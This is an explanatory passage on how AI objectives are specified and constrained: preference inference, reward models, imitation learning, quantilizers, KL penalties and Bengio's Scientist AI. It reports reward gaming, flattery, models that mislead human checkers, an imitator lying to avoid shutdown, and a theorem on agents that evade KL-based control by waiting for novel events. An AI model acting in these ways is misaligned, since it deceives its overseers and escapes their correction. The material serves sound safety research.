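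An agent that tries to infer the operator's mistakes along with his values can't separate the two using only his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly still knows only that $p(R)=\pi$. Any reward function satisfies this equation with some planner, for example one that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward.

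Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity fails here by constructing three unhelpful explanations from the policy itself:

- The person values nothing and follows $\pi$ regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action that $\pi$ prescribes, and picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
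- The person loses 1 for each action that $\pi$ prescribes, and picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these unhelpful explanations takes only slightly longer to write down than the operator's policy $\pi$. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of the operator's habits are mistakes, which the policy doesn't show. If that information takes 100 more bits, a prior like AIXI's makes the sensible explanation about $10^{30}$ times less probable than an unhelpful one. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner in any explanation also gives another of similar length. The same behavior could come from an operator who loves diamond and pursues it well, or from one who hates diamond and pursues its absence extremely badly.

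The result depends on the choice of programming language, as AIXI's prior does, and somebody could choose a language that gives the sensible explanation the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state their claims for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which can't be learned from observation. They note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions. Other researchers have tried to treat biases as sensible ways to save mental effort. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

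De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more hopeful about models that represent what a person believes as well as what they want. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, a model that already includes his hatred of anchovies can infer that he thought the can contained tuna. Such a model can also derive one value from another. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and believes that a vaccine would reduce her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth 6 to her, even if nobody has seen her choose it. The same reasoning could cover catastrophes that people have had no chance to react to because they have never happened.

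This helps an agent to generalise, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the model starts from the plausible normative assumption that people act on their beliefs to pursue what they value. That assumption doesn't settle what the agent should do for a smoker who wants cigarettes only because he believes they are harmless.

### Comparisons and reward models

Engineers mostly learn objectives from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two results is better than to give each a consistent score. They show people pairs of results and train a network, the reward model, to give each result $x$ a number $r(x)$ that explains the choices. The usual formula is

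$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

A difference of 1 means people choose $A$ about 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means about 95%. The engineers then train a policy to get high scores from the reward model. The formula is another version of noisy rationality, so it treats a systematic preference for confident-sounding answers as something people genuinely value.

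Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that the method could teach things that are hard to define in code. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Another was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In 2022, OpenAI used the method on language models, and its raters preferred a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

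Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured in 2022 what happens when engineers optimise too hard against a reward model. They let a large reward model stand in for people's true preferences and trained smaller ones on its judgements. They then optimised policies against the small models and scored the results with the large one. Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a policy's answers have moved from those of the policy it started as, and let $d=\sqrt D$. The gain in the true score closely followed

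$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The first curve describes picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, and the second describes reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model.

Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-$n$, $D$ is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, picking from 10 answers gives a true gain of 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and drops to 1.02 with a million, even though the small model's score keeps rising. The same problem arose when the planner searched too many heating plans, because its world model had errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the true score fell. Their judge was also a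 network, so the curves don't show any faults it shared with the models it trained.

The same problem affected a product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered its users. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Later that year, the Allen Institute for AI published RewardBench 2, a harder test of reward models. Scores on the test were good predictors of how well a reward model would pick the best of several answers, but weaker predictors of the results of reinforcement learning, because those also depended on how closely the reward model and the policy were related.

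### Written rubrics and principles

Developers increasingly describe what they want in words and have a language model judge whether an answer meets that description. A rubric lists specific requirements for a task, often with weights. In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained models using rubrics. On a set of medical questions, these models scored over 25% higher than models trained on a judge's single overall rating.

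Suppose a rubric for a report on a gemstone gives 5 points for describing its cracks, 3 for stating its weight and 2 for clear writing. A report that hides the cracks can still earn half the points. An engineer can see this flaw in the rubric and change the weights, but a fault inside a reward model is much harder to find and fix. The language model that applies the rubric may also misread the rubric or the report. In 2025, researchers at Tencent and Princeton found that language models acting as judges often accepted answers containing only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:".

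In a related 2025 study, Junkai Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the danger to errors in judging the best answers. A policy in training soon stops producing bad answers, and a judge that can't tell excellent answers from good ones then steers it wrong. They recommend writing rubrics by comparing strong answers with one another.

Principles are broader than rubrics and apply to every task. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and contains only a few absolute rules. Claude uses the document to generate training examples and rank possible answers. People can read and debate the constitution, but the formal objective is the score a trained model produces by interpreting it, not the text itself.

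### Errors in written and learned objectives

If a hand-written formula for diamond also counts lonsdaleite, a chemist could notice the error by reading the definition. When the objective is learned, the error may instead lie in the raters' judgement, the examples they saw or the rule that connects their choices with values. If raters compare photographs of stones, a reward model may learn to favour well-cut glass, and nobody can find that mistake by reading the network's parameters.

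A learned objective is easier to correct if its designers allowed for the correction in advance. Suppose a value learner gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that lonsdaleite shouldn't count, and the engineer tells it so. If its rule treats her statement as 99 times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, the probability rises to about 92%, and the agent has no reason to resist. If the probability started at zero, it stays at zero whatever she says, and the agent will oppose her as firmly as a planner that has a hand-written formula and foresees a change to its goal. Developers can correct a reward model by collecting new comparisons and retraining it, provided somebody notices the fault.

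A planner with a fixed formula gains nothing by changing the engineer's opinion of diamond, although it may gain by preventing her from editing the formula. Direct-learning and counterfactual-reward agents gain only information from her, as long as their assumptions hold. But a policy trained on people's ratings can gain by changing their opinions, because training reinforces whatever raises the ratings. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving people a few minutes to check a language model's answers. After training on human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 points on programming problems.

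## Imitating people, and limiting how hard an agent optimises

An agent can also learn from people without inferring an objective from them. An imitator predicts what a demonstrator would do next, and does it. In training, engineers adjust the imitator's policy $\pi$ to make

$$-\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t\mid h_{t-1})$$

as small as possible over recordings of the demonstrator's actions $a_t$, so that the policy gives high probabilities to what the demonstrator did.

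This objective is a formula, but it scores only predictions about actions, not the results of those actions. Suppose a press operator chooses the hot setting 70% of the time at a certain pressure. A perfect imitator does the same. A planner that learned that the cold setting would double the yield would switch at once, but the imitator would keep choosing hot 70% of the time until it saw the operator change. For the same reason, the imitator would put a lead weight on the scale only if the operator would.

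### How small errors compound

An imitator's actions determine which situations it meets next, so one mistake can take it somewhere the recordings never covered. Suppose it errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step in situations that the demonstrator gets into, and may do everything wrong after its first mistake. Until then it has followed the demonstrator exactly, so the probability that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$. That mistake can spoil step $t$ and every later step of a run with $T$ steps. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most

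$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}\le\epsilon\,T^2.$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$, a run of 100 steps has up to 5 bad steps on average, and a run of 200 steps has up to 20. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed this quadratic growth and proposed a remedy. Control passes gradually from the expert to the learner over several training episodes, so the learner practises in situations that its own mistakes produce. The bound then falls to about $\epsilon T$ if mistakes are recoverable.

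In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that learning from recordings alone often avoids quadratic growth too. The reasoning is simplest for an operator who always does the same thing in the same situation. Suppose the imitator chooses among $N$ candidate policies, one of which is the operator's, and has $n$ recordings of complete runs. A candidate that would depart from the operator somewhere in a fraction $p$ of runs matches all the recordings with probability $(1-p)^n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that matches them all has

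$$p\le\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recordings and $\delta=0.05$, $p$ is at most about 1%. The imitator loses nothing in the remaining $1-p$ of runs, so its expected loss is at most $p$ times the maximum value of a run. If a run of any length $T$ is worth at most one good stone, this bound doesn't depend on $T$. If every step can earn a point, the bound grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

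The two results are compatible. The older bound takes the error rate $\epsilon$ as given, but a longer recording contains more steps to learn from, which lowers $\epsilon$. The extra steps help only if what the imitator learns from one step applies to others. If the imitator needs a separate rule for every step, $\ln N$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the quadratic growth can return. Learning is also slower if the operator acts partly at random.

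### An imitator that asks for help

These results assume that runs restart, but a factory with one chamber can't start again after cracking it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator designed for a single run without restarts. It considers many hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy and updates their weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it ranks the hypotheses from highest weight to lowest and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The probability that it takes a given action is the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives that action. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

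| Hypothesis about the operator | Weight | Probability of hot | Probability of cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With $\alpha=0.05$, the imitator keeps all three hypotheses. It chooses hot with probability 0.5 and cold with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.4. With $\alpha=0.2$, it drops hypothesis C and asks for help with probability only 0.1.

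Suppose A is true and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The imitator chooses cold without asking 10% of the time. When it does ask, the operator chooses cold a tenth of the time, which adds another 4%. The total is 14%, compared with 10% for the operator alone. In general, if the kept set includes the true policy and the imitator asks with probability $\theta$, no action becomes more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as under the demonstrator, so an action that the demonstrator would never take still has probability zero.

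Cohen and colleagues prove that the kept set always includes the true policy with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is that policy's prior weight. They also prove that requests for help become rarer. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\le\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

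A third theorem limits how likely a bad event can become if it would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in control.

The limits are extremely loose. With two actions, $w=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, the true policy stays in the set with probability at least 99%, but the bound on requests is about $5\times10^{15}$. An imitator that asked 1% of the time could continue for about $5\times10^{21}$ steps before reaching that bound. With the same numbers, the theorem on bad events gives no useful bound, even over a single step, unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about $10^{-73{,}000}$, so in practice it covers only things the demonstrator would never do.

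The imitator did much better in a small simulation. It imitated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and considered about half a million hypotheses about her. At step 1,000, the hypotheses it still considered plausible gave one recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44. It used the lowest of these, so it made that recommendation without help with probability 0.11. Over 32,768 steps, in most of which no client needed anything, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

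The guarantees require the demonstrator's true policy to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. Designers also have to guess $w$ to choose a suitable $\alpha$.

### Whether imitation is safe

Even a perfect imitator is limited by its demonstrator. If the operator makes 10 grams of diamond in a day's work, so does the machine. It can also work through the night, and a company can run a thousand copies. An imitator of many people can have the skills of both a chemist and an accountant. But it won't find a way of making diamond that none of them would have tried, so imitation is a poor way to make as much diamond as possible.

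An imitator also copies any harmful behaviour in its data. Suppose one operator in 200 steals stones. An imitator that behaves like a randomly chosen operator steals in about 0.5% of runs, and is almost certain to steal at least once in 1,000 runs. Its earlier actions in a run can make theft more likely. If half the thieves switch off the camera first and only 1% of honest operators do, then once the camera is off, the probability that the imitated operator is a thief rises from 0.5% to about 20%. An imitator that switched off the camera by mistake would therefore go on to steal with about 20% probability.

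A model trained without an objective over outcomes can therefore still show goal-seeking behaviour. To predict someone who plans, a network may have to infer what that person wants and how they would get it. Acting on those predictions then furthers the same goal. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human text plausibly leads models to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. A person who believed somebody was about to kill them might lie to prevent it, so a good imitation of that person might also lie to prevent its own shutdown.

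Designers can reduce this risk by choosing demonstrators carefully. They need to trust the demonstrators only to avoid particular outcomes, such as disabling the stop button. But designers can be less sure how demonstrators would behave in situations unlike any they have faced. An operator's good behaviour with one press does not show how she would behave as one of a thousand copies that run a whole industry.

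### Quantilizers

An agent has to depart from its demonstrators to do better than them, and a quantilizer does so by a limited amount. It starts from a base policy that its designers trust, often an imitation of people. It ranks the base policy's possible plans by expected utility and keeps the best ones, which together make up a fraction $q$ of the base policy's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal.

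Let $\beta(a)$ be the base policy's probability of plan $a$ and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. The kept plans become $1/q$ times as likely as before and the others drop to zero, so $Q(a)\le\beta(a)/q$. If $c(a)\ge0$ is the harm that a plan does, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a\beta(a)\,c(a).$$

Expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the base policy. The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is, because this bound holds for every function $c$.

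No other method with this guarantee has higher expected utility than a quantilizer. The guarantee has to cover harm that only a single plan causes, so no plan can become more than $1/q$ times as likely. The best policy within that limit raises the probability of the plans with the highest utility to the maximum, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

The earlier planner's world model predicted 100 grams for the one plan in 1,000 that would yield nothing. Suppose that such a plan also cracks the chamber, which reduces production by 50 grams.

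| Method | Chance of a faulty plan | Expected yield | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the operator | 0.1% | 10.0 g | 0.05 g |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ | 1% | 11.6 g | 0.5 g |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.01$ | 10% | 11.4 g | 5 g |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.001$ | 100% | 0 g | 50 g |

With $q=0.1$, the machine gains 1.6 grams over the operator and loses less than half a gram of that to extra damage, but with $q=0.01$ it does worse than the operator overall. The damage reaches the theoretical limit in every row because the faulty plans always have the highest predicted yields.

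By the same calculation, a quantilizer can safely add only a little skill. At $q=0.01$, its typical plan is about as good as the best of 100 attempts by the operator. To find a plan that the operator would produce once in a million attempts, it needs a $q$ of about one in a million, which may multiply the expected harm by a million.

The guarantee also weakens if the machine makes many choices separately. If it picks from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base policy. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a reasonably fast algorithm for a version of quantilization over sequences of decisions. The base policy also has to vary, because there is nothing to select from if the operator always does the same thing.

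Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the written goal must not leave out large benefits. Suppose half the operators vent the chamber, which has a benefit of 50 that the goal omits, and half don't, which causes a loss of 50 that the goal also omits. These omissions cancel out on average, so imitating the operators is harmless. But if venting lowers the yield slightly, a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ never vents, and loses 50 every time. In such cases only plain imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* defends the usual assumption by arguing that teachers may forget to penalise some failures, but shouldn't forget the ones they often commit themselves.

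Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. Each task's written reward had a flaw that an agent could exploit. In pinball, for instance, a player can score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Agents that maximised the written reward exploited these flaws in all three tasks, and quantilizers achieved better true scores than those agents. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ was clearly better than imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task in which the guarantee applied. Carey notes that the programs could only approximate the ideal quantilizer, since they learned from a limited sample of demonstrations.

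Picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers from a language model has a similar guarantee. An answer can be picked only if it is among the $n$, so its probability is at most $n$ times what it would be in a single sample, and the same bound on harm holds with $n$ in place of $1/q$.

### Penalties for departing from a base policy

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they usually subtract a penalty from its reward for departing from a base policy, which is typically the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

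$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

If the new policy always does something that the base policy does with probability $p$, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$. The divergence is therefore about 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the base policy does it once in 22,000 times, and infinite if the base policy never does it.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that without a penalty, training reduces a model to repeating its highest-scoring outputs. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\beta(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}$, where $\beta(a)$ is the answer's probability under the base policy and $r(a)$ is its reward. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, the usual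 answer has a base probability of 90% and a reward of 1, and a rarer answer has the remaining 10% and a reward of 4. The rarer answer's probability then rises to 69%.

The penalty protects people only as far as the base policy resembles the people they trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this protection fails when the base policy is a learned prediction of those people. Suppose the operator never touches the scale, but the imitator predicts a 1% chance that they will. The imitator is accurate by the usual measure, KL(operator ‖ imitator), which is only about 0.01. An agent that touches the scale 1% of the time matches the imitator exactly and so receives no penalty, but KL(agent ‖ operator) is infinite.

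Their theorem describes how an agent could exploit such doubts. Take an ideal Bayesian imitator that, like AIXI, considers every program and gives shorter ones more weight. For each hypothesis about the operator, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, such as a power cut on a Sunday, and then predicts that the operator will pursue reward as effectively as possible. No recording can distinguish the two hypotheses, because the event has never happened. If the second takes $\Delta$ more bits to write, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the first one's weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and pursue reward from then on, with a total divergence from the imitator of at most about $\Delta$ bits. If $\Delta$ is 30, that is about 21 nats, which is negligible per action over a million actions.

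More recordings barely help. With more of them, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Other ways to measure the departure can be worse. For example, if the designers only limit the total probability that the agent may shift between actions to 1%, the agent can move that whole 1% to the plan with the highest reward, even if the operator would never carry out that plan.

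To test whether anything like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral-8x7B to play a teacher in a written conversation. The unmodified model played the student and also served as the base policy. The agent's reward depended on how positive another program rated the student's replies. Instead of a penalty, the researchers imposed a strict budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

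With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence. Continuing it took very little more, because the base model assigns high probability to a repeated pattern continuing. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's transcripts to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons.

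The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little penalty, switch a learned base policy to a simple pattern that people wouldn't follow. It doesn't test the most worrying part of the theorem, that the best plans for gaining reward are simple enough to incur little penalty. Cohen and colleagues say this, and add that the system was too weak to show the full failure.

A learned base policy can fail in the opposite way if its distribution over actions is too narrow. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examined policies that output a number, such as a force, with some spread around it. For two such policies with the same spread $\sigma$ and averages that differ by 1, the divergence is $1/(2\sigma^2)$, which is 50 for a spread of 0.1 and 5,000 for a spread of 0.01. When the researchers reduced the spread of a base policy with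 reasonably good averages, the penalty became enormous and learning slowed or failed.

The imitator that asks for help offers a way around the theorem. As long as the hypotheses it keeps include the operator's true policy, it never gives an action a higher probability than she would. The penalty for departing from the imitator is therefore always at least as large as the penalty for the same departure from the operator, and the penalty for touching the scale is infinite. The agent has to stop and ask for help whenever no allowed action remains. Nobody knows how to build a practical version of this imitator. A group of ordinary networks could stand in for the hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all fail to account for the same thing. They expect the method to allow performance somewhat above human level,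 but not the best that a superhuman planner could achieve.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of that work, is now developing a system called Scientist AI at his non-profit organisation, LawZero. It is built around a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, and is meant to neither imitate people nor pursue outcomes.

The design first rewrites its training data to separate facts from claims. If a supplier's email describes a batch of carbon as pure, the data records only that the supplier wrote this on a certain date. "The batch is pure" becomes a separate statement whose truth is unknown, and the predictor has to consider it as a possible explanation of the email. Suppose half of all batches are pure, and the supplier describes every pure batch as pure, but also 60% of the impure ones. An imitator would continue the email in the supplier's voice, while the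 predictor should answer that the batch is pure with probability 62.5%.

A second network, the explainer, proposes other statements that might be relevant to a question, such as "the supplier has a laboratory". The predictor estimates their probabilities too and combines them into its answer, so people can inspect the reasons for it.

Bengio and colleagues require the training to be *consequence-invariant*, which means engineers may never reward, reject or select a predictor because of what happened after somebody used its answers. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but no version of it gains an advantage in training from the effects it brings about. Ordinary, auditable code makes any decisions. The code also uses the predictor to estimate how much an answer or action would raise the risk of serious harm compared with staying silent, and withholds that answer or action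 if the increase is too great.

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm despite this check. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those with a similar training loss, before training favours any of them. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor})\le C\,R.$$

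If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. Those values are invented, and the case for safety depends on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, which few predictors would produce by chance. They expect $C$ to be small because nothing in training rewards harm.

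The argument for a small $C$ is more doubtful. Training for accuracy might still produce a mesa-optimiser of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to either reveal its planning in the explanations or keep misreporting risks, which would raise its training loss. They accept that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

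Another objection is that a predictor can't stay neutral if its forecasts change the world. If it publicly predicts a carbon shortage, buyers may hoard carbon and cause one, but a forecast of plenty would also come true, so accuracy doesn't determine which forecast to publish. In the design, the auditable code, not the network, chooses between them by explicit criteria. Somebody still has to write those criteria, and they amount to a formal goal.

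Separating facts from claims may also be difficult. A statement might be common because it is true or because people copy it from one another, and the predictor can tell which only if it has other evidence. Bengio and colleagues assume, as a hypothesis to test, that the predictor will usually settle on true explanations because one fact can account for many independent reports. They specify what rewriting the data must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

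As of July 2026, Scientist AI was a design with a mathematical argument and proposed experiments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes plans to use the system to block harmful actions by other AIs and to help scientists form hypotheses. It also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor's training, but a system that withholds risky answers will sometimes withhold useful ones. The safety argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor, though LawZero is working on such agents.

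The last exclusion may matter most, because people want AI that acts. In 2016, Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems that only answer questions will lose out to agents, which are more useful and can learn better by choosing their own data and experiments. Scientist AI could run a diamond press if a simple program proposed plans, rejected those with too high a predicted risk, and carried out the one with the highest predicted yield. But that program would be an explicit planner. Suppose one random plan in 10,000 is dangerous but passes the risk check because of a gap in the predictor's knowledge, and the same gap raises its predicted yield above that of any safe plan. A program that searched 10,000 plans would have a 63% chance of finding such a plan and carrying it out. If the program instead picked at random from the 1% of plans with the highest predicted yields, as a quantilizer does, the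 chance of carrying out a dangerous plan would be about 1%.
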